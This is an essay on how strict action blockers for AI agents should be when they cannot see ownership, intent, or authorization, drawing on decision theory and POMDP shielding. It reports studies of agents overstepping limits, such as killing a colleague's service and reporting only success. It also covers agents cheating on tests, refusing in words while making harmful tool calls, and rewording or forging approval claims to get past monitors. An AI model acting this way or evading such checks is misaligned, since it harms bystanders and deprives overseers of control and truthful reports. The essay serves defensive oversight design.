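# How conservative an action blocker should be when it cannot see the agent's state

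## What an action blocker sees and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to run shell commands, edit files, send messages, move money or change records on a person's behalf. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, called a *tool call*, that names an operation and its arguments. Other software runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then produces its next request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop.

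An *action blocker* is a component outside the agent that allows or stops each proposed action before it runs. Engineers also call it a guardrail, gate, monitor or reviewer. It can be a fixed list of forbidden commands, a second language model with a written policy, or a *shield*, which engineers compute from a mathematical model of the environment and which carries a stated safety guarantee. The blocker usually has only part of the information needed to tell whether an action is safe. A lenient blocker lets harmful actions through, and a strict one stops work that somebody wanted done.

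### The cancelled job

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the blocker in the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user says "cancel my job". The agent queries the computing cluster, picks the job with the closest name, and tries to delete it.

The blocker receives the user's three words and a deletion command containing a job identifier, neither of which shows whose job it is. Anthropic's blocker stops the call because the user may have meant a different job and this one may belong to somebody else. The block saves a colleague's work if the job was theirs, but it is a mistake if the job was the user's own, causing a short delay and some irritation. The blocker has to give the same answer in both cases because it receives the same information.

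### Four kinds of hidden state

*Hidden state* means the facts the blocker cannot observe that determine whether an action is safe. In work on language-model agents, these facts fall into roughly four kinds.

The blocker cannot see the agent's reasoning or goal. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what a command will affect, text planted by an attacker has redirected it (*prompt injection*), or it pursues a goal of its own. All four can produce the same deletion command. The motive matters less for the cancelled job, because deleting a colleague's work does the same damage either way. It matters more when the harm is spread over several calls that each look innocent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous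 human oversight* that a model which hides its intent may still submit a request that looks benign.

A blocker may also be unable to see what the agent has read. The agent may have got the job identifier from a real query or from a web page containing hostile instructions, or it may have made the identifier up. Anthropic's designers deliberately keep tool results away from their blocker because hostile text enters through them, and they accept that the blocker therefore cannot tell a looked-up identifier from an invented one. They also remove the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot persuade the blocker to allow an action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that does receive tool outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning.

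A third kind of fact is about the environment: who owns a resource, whether something healthy still depends on it, and whether anyone can undo the change. Permission to run a command does not settle these. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 268 cases in which a new task needs something that a running task already holds, and the agent has enough system privileges to remove the obstacle. Across 17 models, agents completed their own task by disrupting the other one in 44.5% of runs. In one run, an agent that needed a graphics processor killed the live service using it and reported only that training had started. In another, an agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free a room for a client.

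The last kind is what the user authorized, which is separate from ownership. An administrator may be allowed to cancel a colleague's job, and a user who owns two jobs may have wanted to cancel only the other one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests authorization with fifty scenarios. Each keeps the operation fixed, including the amount and the recipient, and changes only the evidence of permission, so that the operation is allowed in two contexts and forbidden in two. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked it. A blocker that always allows or always blocks therefore gets half the cases wrong. Agents also seem to overstep more when the user has specified less. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing the statement of consent from otherwise harmless tasks raised the rate of out-of-scope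 actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. If that holds generally, harmful proposals are more common when the blocker has the least evidence of what the user authorized.

Much of the mathematics of blocking comes from control theory, which uses "state" more broadly to mean the condition of the whole system at a given moment, in enough detail to work out what could happen next. In the drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, the state is the grid cell the drone occupies, and the model gives every cell, every action and the probability that wind pushes the drone off course. Partial observability means that the shield has this model but not the drone's exact position. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) work on this sort of problem in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, where they know how the system moves but its sensors sometimes misread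 its position.

The cancelled job involves a different kind of ignorance, because a relevant fact never reached the blocker. No sensor misread anything, and nobody had listed the cluster's possible states or assigned them probabilities. Some theorists make the four kinds fit the control theorist's definition by counting the agent's memory and the user's permissions as part of the system. But a shield's guarantee holds only for the model behind it, so it doesn't protect owners if the model leaves out ownership.

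### Counting the errors

A blocker can be wrong in two ways. A *missed harm* is a harmful action that it allows. *Over-blocking* is stopping actions that were legitimate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week (the numbers are invented):

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the blocker allows, here 4 in 20, or 20%. The *false-block rate* is the share of legitimate actions that it stops, here 49 in 980, or 5%. Statisticians call the last two the false-negative and false-positive rates. Together, those two make up the blocker's *operating point*.

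Even with a false-block rate of 5%, 49 of the 65 stops in the table, or three in four, hit legitimate work because the base rate of harmful actions is low. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the blocker would produce 160 correct stops and 40 wrong ones at the same operating point, and users would think much better of it.

A blocker can also stop an action without having judged it. Most blockers that use a language model stop the action when the model's reply is unusable. This is a sensible default, but it can make the miss rate look better than the model's judgement warrants. In one run by Jing and colleagues, a small model had to lay out its findings and evidence in a set structure. The blocker stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those stops happened because the software could not parse the reply, and only 10 of the 80 lawful operations ran. When the experimenters forced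 the output into a valid format, the blocker still stopped every forbidden operation but let 71 lawful ones run, so the miss rate alone would not have distinguished the two versions.

When a blocker does judge, its mistakes have several causes. *StepGuard* (2026) manually classifies 575 errors made by a blocker that checks each step. Of the 268 misses, the largest group, 19.8%, were failures to detect malicious intent. Misunderstood tools, misjudged limits of authorization or privacy, and risks that built up over several steps accounted for 17.5% each. In about a quarter of the 307 false blocks, the context looked suspicious but the agent had handled it safely.

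### Moving the threshold and improving the view

Many blockers give each action a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and stop it when the score reaches a *blocking threshold*. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing block and may add new ones, so the miss rate falls or stays the same, while the false-block rate rises or stays the same. For the actions in the table, a lower threshold might stop two more harmful actions but also 98 more legitimate ones, which would reduce the miss rate from 20% to 10% and raise the false-block rate from 5% to 15%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

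No threshold can separate cases that look alike. Suppose 100 requests to cancel a job look identical to the blocker, but 10 of them target someone else's job. Allowing all 100 misses all 10 harmful ones, and stopping them all blocks the 90 legitimate ones. Stopping a random 30% gives, on average, a miss rate of 70% and a false-block rate of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% whatever fraction is stopped, which is no better than guessing. If the blocker can look up who owns each job, both rates can drop to zero for errors about ownership.

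*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how the information available to a blocker limits its accuracy. Let I be that information, and let r(β | I) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using only I can achieve while missing at most a share β of harmful actions. Plotted against β, r(β | I) forms a frontier that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can get below. If I′ contains everything in I and more, then r(β | I′) ≤ r(β | I) for every β, but the extra information lowers the rate only if it bears on the decision. Ray therefore asks developers to report a target operating point, say at most 5% missed and 10% falsely blocked, instead of a single score averaged over all thresholds.

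Ray also built a test in which the hidden fact is the source of an instruction. Each pair has identical tool calls and instruction text, but in one case the text came from the user and in the other from an untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the action can only score 50%. Showing the source helps only if the blocker is able to use it. With the source visible, a judge model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized case as riskier 96.7% of the time, while one with 3 billion scored 56.1% and one with half a billion scored 50%.

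*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the cancelled job directly. Agents running on two small local models faced 60 synthetic conflicts over files, ports, locks and computing capacity. A list of forbidden operations that took no account of ownership prevented all the harm, but agents finished only 15% of tasks with one model and 6.7% with the other. A blocker with a record of who held each resource, and whether the holder was still healthy, also prevented all the harm, and agents finished 93.3% and 90%. Better observation does not account for all of the difference, because the better-informed blocker could also propose alternatives, and 73 of its 120 conflict runs finished that way.

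More text does not always help a blocker. Anthropic's blocker did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only tool calls, without even the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but stopped things users had plainly asked for. These results are consistent with Ray's theorem, which concerns the best possible rule, because a real classifier can handle extra text badly. Some of that text also comes from the agent under review. Ray found that adding a short phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judge models by 20 to 60 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues hit a similar problem when an early version of their blocker accepted a forged task identifier as proof of ownership. Information is worth adding when neither the agent nor an attacker can write it,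 as with the cluster's authenticated record of who submitted the job.

The frontier also describes one decision at a time. When a block changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on a fixed set of actions are not enough to predict how a whole session will go.

### What a blocker can do besides yes and no

The blocker's basic responses are to allow the call or block it. A block can come with a reason, as in the designs from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives the agent a chance to find a safer route. For the cancelled job, the reason might be that the user never named this job, and the agent could then list the jobs under the user's account. *StepGuard* keeps the blocker's rationale from the agent. This has some merit, because an explanation that helps a well-meaning agent also helps a hijacked one work out what to try next. OpenAI pairs the reason with an instruction not to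 pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

The blocker can also look for more information before ruling. OpenAI's reviewer may run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This is the obvious move in the running example, because one query to the cluster would show who owns the job. The query would not show which job the user meant, so the blocker needs *escalation* for that, which passes the decision to a person. Finally, the blocker can stop the session. Both companies' systems limit repeated denials, and after that limit the agent may not simply keep trying. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) combines several of these responses. In its design, the blocker gives corrective feedback, and if the agent runs out of retries, the blocker permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history.

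A blocker that understands the resource can do more than allow or block an action. Zhu and colleagues' blocker can run an operation under a limit, offer a substitute, wait for the current holder to finish, or accept a one-time override for one named resource. The response affects how much harm an error does. A wrongful block is a nuisance if it leads to a quick retry, but it may waste hours of work if it ends a long session. Both count equally toward the false-block rate.

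### A block is not a refusal

A *refusal* is when a language model declines a request as a result of its training. A block happens outside the model and does not depend on its cooperation. Trębacz and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote, separating the policy a model has learned to follow from what the local environment enforces.

The difference matters because a model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *Mind the GAP*, a 2026 benchmark paper by Cartagena and Teixeira, describes a frontier model that cited data protection protocols in reply to a request for clinical data, but called the tools to query and export the data in the same response. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tested open-weight models, 33.6% of the harmful calls that went ahead came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026)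 compared matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that five older open-weight models refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Newer models may well do better, but a blocker that took a written refusal as a sign of safety would be judging the model's text instead of its tool calls.

Confusing the two also distorts measurement, because a well-behaved agent makes any blocker look good. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether three coding agents would take forbidden routes or destructive shortcuts, with a gate in front of the service. An agent tried to take one in only 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 of the resulting requests. In the other 85 steps the gate had nothing to stop, so the lack of harm there was due to the agents. Without a gate, requests of the same kind reached the service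 in 7 of 45 runs. Those runs used a different instruction file and the counts are small, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the agent's restraint determines how often it attempts harmful actions, and the blocker's miss rate applies only to those attempts.

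## Decision theory: when the expected cost favours blocking

A blocker that cannot tell a safe action from a harmful one can still compare what each mistake would cost. The *expected cost* of a choice is the average cost of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, given what the blocker has observed. Let C_M be the cost of a missed harm and C_B the cost of a false block, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

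Allowing the action is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_B. Blocking is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C_B ≤ p × C_M, which rearranges to p ≥ C_B / (C_M + C_B).

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| Missed harm : false block | Blocking threshold |
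|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 |
| 10:1 | 0.091 |
| 1000:1 | about 0.001 |

At a ratio of 10:1, the blocker should stop some actions that are 90% likely to be legitimate. Banks often do the same. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which derives the general form of the rule, gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably genuine.

Elkan also warns against measuring the entries in a cost table from different baselines. In a well-known set of loan data, refusing a good customer cost 1 and refusing a bad one cost 0, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash either way. Similarly, a correct block may not be free. If every block causes the same delay, blocking always costs C_B and the threshold becomes C_B / C_M. When C_M is ten times C_B, the threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.091, so the change makes little difference when C_M is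 much larger than C_B.

### When the evidence is weak

The effect of hidden state is easier to follow in odds. The odds of harm are p / (1 − p), and the blocker should block when they reach C_B / C_M. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it occurs with harmful actions to how often it occurs with legitimate ones. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) work out this ratio in *When Policies Change Probabilities* for a signal that is right with probability q, whether the action is harmful or legitimate. A warning multiplies the odds by q / (1 − q), and an all-clear divides them by the same number.

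Suppose 2% of proposed actions are harmful, as in the earlier table of 1,000 actions. The signal then moves p as follows:

| Reliability of the signal | p after an all-clear | p after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 0.11% | 28% |

With costs at 10:1, a blocker that has the 55% or the 80% signal should allow everything, because even a warning leaves p below the 9.1% threshold. At 1000:1 it should block everything, even with the 95% signal, because an all-clear still leaves p slightly above the threshold for that ratio. In all these cases, the base rate and the cost ratio determine the blocker's decision, regardless of which action it is judging.

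Hidden state tends to produce weak signals of this kind. In the cancelled job, reading the deletion command more carefully barely moves p.

Kudum and colleagues asked four language models to estimate the probability that a code patch would fail its tests, combined each estimate with a second model's score, and then applied the costs in ordinary code. They kept the costs out of the prompt because reviewers shown the costs reported different probabilities for the same patch. When both errors cost the same, the combined systems accepted between 58% and 68% of patches. When accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much as rejecting a good one, every combined system rejected every patch. By design, half the patches were bad, so p started at 0.5, and the scores were too weak to bring it below the acceptance threshold of 0.091 for any patch. In a project with mostly good patches, the same scores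 might allow some to be accepted.

As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out, the base rate and the costs affect the best policy only through the ratio of two products: the share of harmful cases times the cost of missing one, and the share of legitimate cases times the cost of stopping one. Multiplying the cost of missing a harmful case by ten therefore has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the prior odds of harm by ten.

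### Rare harm and many false blocks

Suppose 100 of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a blocker has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% (again, invented figures). It stops 90 of the harmful actions and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so about 8% of its 1,089 stops are correct.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. With the invented figures, too, halving the miss rate to 5% raises the share of stops that are correct only from 8.3% to 8.7%, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% raises it to 47%.

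The blocker can be worth having even though a user who sees eleven wrong stops for every right one may well decide that it is broken. Compared with no blocker, it prevents 90 harms but adds 999 false blocks, so it is the better choice if a missed harm is more than about 11 times as bad as a false block. Blocking everything would prevent the last 10 harms but add another 98,901 false blocks, so it becomes the better policy only if a missed harm is more than about 9,890 times as bad as a false block. Between those two ratios, the blocker is better than both alternatives.

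### What a check is worth

So far the blocker has decided using only the evidence it started with, but it may also be able to check before deciding. In the cancelled job example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the job belongs to somebody else. Deleting a colleague's job costs 100, wrongly stopping the user costs 1, and querying the cluster for the owner costs 0.1. Assume for the moment that the query is always right and that only the job's ownership is in doubt.

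| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Block | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Check, then decide | 0.1 |

Without the query, the blocker should block, because 5% is well above the threshold of 1/101, or about 1%. With the query, it makes no mistakes, and its only loss comes from running the query. The query would be worth running if that loss were below 0.95.

This *value of information* comes entirely from the chance that the answer will change the decision. If the blocker were going to allow the deletion whatever the answer, the expected cost would stay at 5 and the query would add 0.1. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proves more generally that a scoring rule based on how far a check reduces the risk of an already chosen action will never recommend a check, because new evidence does not change that risk on average.

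The value of the check depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose the cluster's records are out of date and the query is right 90% of the time. A reply that the user owns the job then lowers p to 0.6%, which is low enough to allow the deletion. Counting the remaining errors, the total expected cost is about 0.70, which is still below 0.95, but most of the gain is lost. If the query is right only 80% of the time, a favourable reply leaves p at 1.3%. The blocker should then block whatever the reply, so the query cannot improve its decision.

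Wang and colleagues show that the best response to the same doubtful fact can change more than once as the stakes rise. With the 90% query and the other numbers unchanged, the blocker should allow the deletion without checking when a lost job costs less than about 4, check when it costs between about 4 and 150, and block without checking above that. A perfect check remains worthwhile however high the stakes, provided it costs less than the avoidable loss from blocking, which is 0.95 here.

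They also built a gate on this principle for agents that act on remembered facts, such as a customer's address stored sixty days ago. In one test they held the action and the evidence fixed and changed only the size of the possible loss. The gate ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium ones and 62.8% of high ones. At the high level it approved no harmful actions, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss had a harmful-approval rate of 64.2%. In their main simulated environment the gate let no harmful action through, but an approved action ran in only 44% of cases. When they moved the core of the gate to a different environment, harmful actions ran in 7.9% of cases. The principle is sound, but a working gate also needs a correct list of the facts an action depends on and a fair estimate of how reliable each check is.

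The cancelled job shows why the list matters. Suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points come from the chance that the job is a colleague's, and the other 2 from the chance that the user meant a different job of their own, with equal damage either way. Even if a perfect ownership check confirms that the job is the user's, p is still about 2%, twice the threshold, so the blocker should then ask the user.

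### Errors over a long session

An agent may propose hundreds of actions in one session. If each of 200 legitimate actions has a 1% chance of being falsely blocked, and the errors are independent, the chance that none are blocked is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. With a false-block rate of 0.1%, it is 82%. For nine in ten of these sessions to run uninterrupted, the false-block rate has to be about 1 in 1,900.

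Missed harms build up more slowly because harmful proposals are rarer. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and the blocker misses 10% of them, one action in 10,000 is a missed harm, and about 2% of 200-action sessions would contain at least one.

The average number of errors per session is the same whether or not errors are independent, but correlated errors are concentrated in fewer sessions. If a blocker misclassifies one deployment command as dangerous, a session that needs the command fifty times may get fifty false blocks, while most other sessions get none. Fewer sessions are then interrupted than the formula suggests, but each interrupted session has many more false blocks. Correlation also matters when an agent retries. If attempts were independent, an agent that submitted a harmful action five times in different words would get it past a blocker with a 10% miss rate 41% of the time. That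 figure may be too high for an agent that rewords at random, because a blocker that detects the harm once will probably detect it again, and too low for an agent that learns from each block what to change.

One harmful proposal can make others more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) among agents that could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Catching the cheat did not undo the exposure, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

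Vaid's agents cheated on a shared coding task, which differs from deleting someone's files, and they worked from a common record that many deployed agents lack. Where agents do share their work, though, C_M should include the later harms that a miss encourages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a similar effect in a cost model of human review. If every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether that harm exceeds the cost of a review. If errors spread through unreviewed actions, each extra unreviewed action adds more expected harm than the last, and reviewing only some actions can be best.

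### The base rate depends on the agent

Base rates depend at least as much on the agent as on the work, although the calculations above treated 2% and 0.1% as properties of the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one failure that Faisal describes, which closely resembles the cancelled job, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

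Suppose these percentages were shares of actions instead of runs, and both agents had the blocker with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate. An action that the blocker would allow has a 0.08% chance of being harmful if it comes from the agent at 0.8%, and about a 15% chance if it comes from the agent at 62.8%. If allowing a harmful action is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is 9.1%, so the blocker should stop even those actions of the second agent that look clean to it.

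These are test scenarios, however, which Gray Swan designed to see whether agents would cheat. The uncertainty ranges are also wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an average of 4.1% with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. In real use the rates are probably far lower. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, and none at its highest severity, over tens of millions of internal coding sessions. That is less than one alert per 10,000 sessions, and many of the alerts came from deliberate testing. But the alerts are not confirmed harms, and the count leaves out anything the monitor missed. The ranking of agents may carry over to ordinary work better than the rates do, though the tracker's figures don't show whether it does.

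Instructions also change the base rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises under three different prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the plain prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, but for four models a stricter prompt increased it.

A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it. Elkan proves a formula that is equivalent to multiplying the old odds of harm by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. Suppose a blocker was calibrated on a test set in which half the actions were harmful, and it gives an action a score of 0.9. If only one action in a thousand is harmful in deployment, the corrected probability of harm is 0.9%. Without the correction, a team would expect 90% of the actions blocked at that score to be harmful, when more than 99% would be legitimate.

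Elkan's formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that harmful actions look the same as before. This assumption is doubtful when a team changes agents. In Kouremetis's tests, the kind of cheating changed under the strict prompt, as well as the amount. The models that still cheated moved from searching the web for answers towards probing the test infrastructure.

### Can anyone set the costs?

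The rule can be applied without knowing what a deleted experiment or an irritated engineer costs. Elkan notes that costs need not be in money, and only their ratio affects the decision. Anyone who sets a threshold has already chosen a ratio, perhaps without noticing. Stopping actions at p = 0.2, for example, treats a missed harm as four times as bad as a false block. Stating the ratio makes it easier to criticise.

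A rough estimate of the ratio can also be enough. In the example with 100,000 actions, people who put the ratio at 20 and people who put it at 5,000 should all prefer that blocker to having none or to blocking everything. Drummond and Holte's *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes a similar point about comparing two classifiers, that it can be enough to know which side of a crossing point the true ratio is on. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixes seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9 in advance and reports results for all of them. Developers of blockers could easily do the same.

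A single ratio for all actions is harder to defend. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 40.7% of them as causing no real damage and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. People choose which incidents to post, so these shares are weak evidence of how common each level is, but severity varies widely. One value of C_M would be far too high for most of these incidents and far too low for a few. In Elkan's card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of that payment. A blocker can likewise use a higher C_M for deleting a database than for deleting a temporary file.

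The complaint is partly right, because the burden of a false block falls on the user, while a missed harm may fall on a colleague who never agreed to the risk. Any ratio between these losses weighs one person's time against another person's work. Decision theory cannot determine whose losses should count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss function encodes this choice, and they recommend documenting and auditing the function.

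### Catastrophic harm

If C_M is a million times C_B, the threshold is about one in a million. No language model estimates p that accurately, so the blocker would stop every action to which it assigned that C_M. If C_M is infinite, any p above zero is enough to justify blocking. The calculation may therefore be useless when the stakes are highest.

For a small class of actions, "always block, or ask a person" seems acceptable. It becomes a problem when the class grows to cover everything. Almost any action, even listing the files in a folder, could be part of a disastrous plan, but the relevant p is the chance that *this* action causes the disaster. Blocking can also be dangerous, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a live database, so C_B can be extreme too.

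Changing the options often helps more than refining p. As shown above, a perfect check with little overhead stays worthwhile at any stakes, while an imperfect one eventually stops being worthwhile as the stakes rise. Suspending a job instead of deleting it reduces C_M. Wang and colleagues also add a limit to their gate. Even when the expected loss is acceptable, the action may run only if the probability of a loss above a set size is below a fixed cap. This keeps a tiny chance of disaster from dominating every average, but somebody has to choose the cap and justify it on grounds outside the expected-cost rule. Worst-case filtering goes further and ignores probabilities.

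### When p is itself unknown

The most serious difficulty is that the blocker never observes p. It has a score from a model, and the score may be wrong.

For a single decision, expected cost is linear in p, so only the average value of p matters. If p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the blocker should act as if it were 0.10. Often a range for p is enough to decide. If p is between 0.02 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.001 means blocking, because the whole range is above it. If the threshold is 0.091, the range extends to both sides of it, which makes a check more valuable.

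This reply is much weaker when the estimate is wrong in the same direction thousands of times, or when an attacker is trying to make it wrong. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied filters that screen documents for planted falsehoods before a language model reads them. One of their own filters used a threshold computed from a stated cost ratio, as this section recommends. It caught every document in a set of poisoned medical documents. They then padded the poisoned documents with shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones, and the filter missed 98.6% of them. It still ranked a poisoned document above a clean one about 95% of the time, but the scores had shifted, so the threshold was in the wrong place. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false blocks reduced the miss rate to 32.1%.

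The filter failed because its probabilities were wrong, although the rule for choosing a threshold was correct throughout. A developer therefore has to recheck the scores against labelled actions whenever the agent, the instructions or the likely attackers change. The developer should expect thresholds at high cost ratios to fail first, because they depend on distinguishing a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%, which few teams have enough confirmed harmful actions to do.

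## Worst-case theory: blocking what might be unsafe in any possible state

A developer who does not trust a blocker's probabilities can build one that doesn't use them. It keeps a list of the states that are still possible and blocks any action that could lead to harm from at least one of them. This rule comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically how a system can behave. Researchers in the field have mostly applied it to simulated robots and grid worlds, where they can prove its guarantees.

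### Tracking what is still possible

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has sets of states, actions and observations. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a moves the system from state s to state s′ (a *transition*), and O(z | a, s′) is the probability that the agent then observes z. The agent never observes s′ itself.

A small version of the cancelled job needs only four states:

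- *own*: the job identifier points to a running job of the user's
- *other*: it points to a colleague's running job
- *done*: the request is settled and nobody has lost anything
- *lost*: the agent has deleted a colleague's job

The agent can delete the job, look up its owner, or wait. Deleting turns *own* into *done* and *other* into *lost*, and the cluster returns the same message, "job deleted", in both cases. The lookup changes nothing and always returns the correct owner. While the agent waits, the cluster may restart and reassign its identifiers, which can turn *own* into *other*. For simplicity, *other* never turns back into *own*.

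A belief b gives each state a probability. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | a, s′) × Σ b(s) P(s′ | s, a) / N

The sum runs over all states s, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief support B is the set of states whose probability is above zero. As Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, point out, updating the support takes only a list of what is possible:

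B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | a, s′) > 0}

In words, collect every state that the action could lead to from any state in B, then strike out those that could not have produced the observation. In the example, the support shrinks when the agent looks and grows when it waits:

| Action and observation | States it could lead to | New support |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | {own, other} |
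| Look up: "the user's" | {own, other} | {own} |
| Wait: no news | {own, other} | {own, other} |
| Look up: "the user's" | {own, other} | {own} |
| Delete: "job deleted" | {done} | {done} |

If the agent had deleted the job straight after waiting, the support would have become {done, lost}, and the cluster's message would not have shown which of the two was true.

### The winning region

Carr and colleagues built their shield for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The designer marks some states as AVOID and some as REACH. A support is *winning* if some way of choosing actions from it enters AVOID with probability zero and arrives in REACH with probability one. A *winning region* is a set of winning supports. The shield permits an action only if every support that could come next, whatever the agent observes, lies in the winning region.

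*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery floor that moves one cell at a time but sometimes overshoots by one. The robot is in the second or third cell of a row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell, so the shield blocks the move, although the robot would reach the obstacle only if it started in the third cell and slipped.

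A short loop finds the winning region for a shield that only has to avoid bad states. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) describes the loop for fully visible states, and the same loop works for supports. It first marks every support that contains an AVOID state as losing, then blocks each action that could lead to a losing support. It marks any support left with no actions as losing too, and repeats until nothing changes.

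The sizes of the probabilities don't matter because, if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. Carr and colleagues take this result from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). It holds because a path to a bad state has a probability above zero exactly when its starting state and all its steps do, so making a step less likely never makes the path impossible. Junges and colleagues also prove that every smaller support inside a winning one is winning, so ruling out a state can make more actions safe but never makes a safe action unsafe.

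A designer can therefore compute the shield without knowing how often the cluster reassigns identifiers, as long as the model includes reassignment as a possible transition. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield with both AVOID and REACH states remains valid in any environment that has exactly the same possible transitions as the model. If the shield has only AVOID states, the model may also include transitions that the environment lacks, because they can only make the shield stricter. With REACH states, such a transition can invalidate the shield, because it may be the model's only way to the goal.

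A missing transition is worse. Suppose the designer forgot that identifiers can be reassigned. After the wait, the support would still be {own}, the shield would permit the deletion, and the agent might destroy a colleague's job. The model predicts the message "job deleted", so nothing would reveal the mistake. If the environment instead produces an observation that the model rules out, the support becomes empty, and the blocker can at least end the session.

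### Avoiding harm and still finishing

A blocker that looks only one step ahead can leave an agent with no permitted action. Suppose it lets a database migration start because starting does no damage. Halfway through, both continuing and rolling back might lose data, so it blocks both. The loop described above prevents this by marking the halfway point as losing, so the blocker doesn't let the migration start.

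Even then, the agent may never reach its goal. Junges and colleagues distinguish a *deadlock-free* region, where some permitted action always keeps the agent inside, from a *productive* one, where a path inside the region also leads to the goal. In the example, if the lookup shows that the job is a colleague's, the agent can only look again or wait forever, which harms nobody but never finishes the task. Learning agents do settle into this kind of behaviour. In one of Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach. Its average reward was −100, when the best possible was 991.

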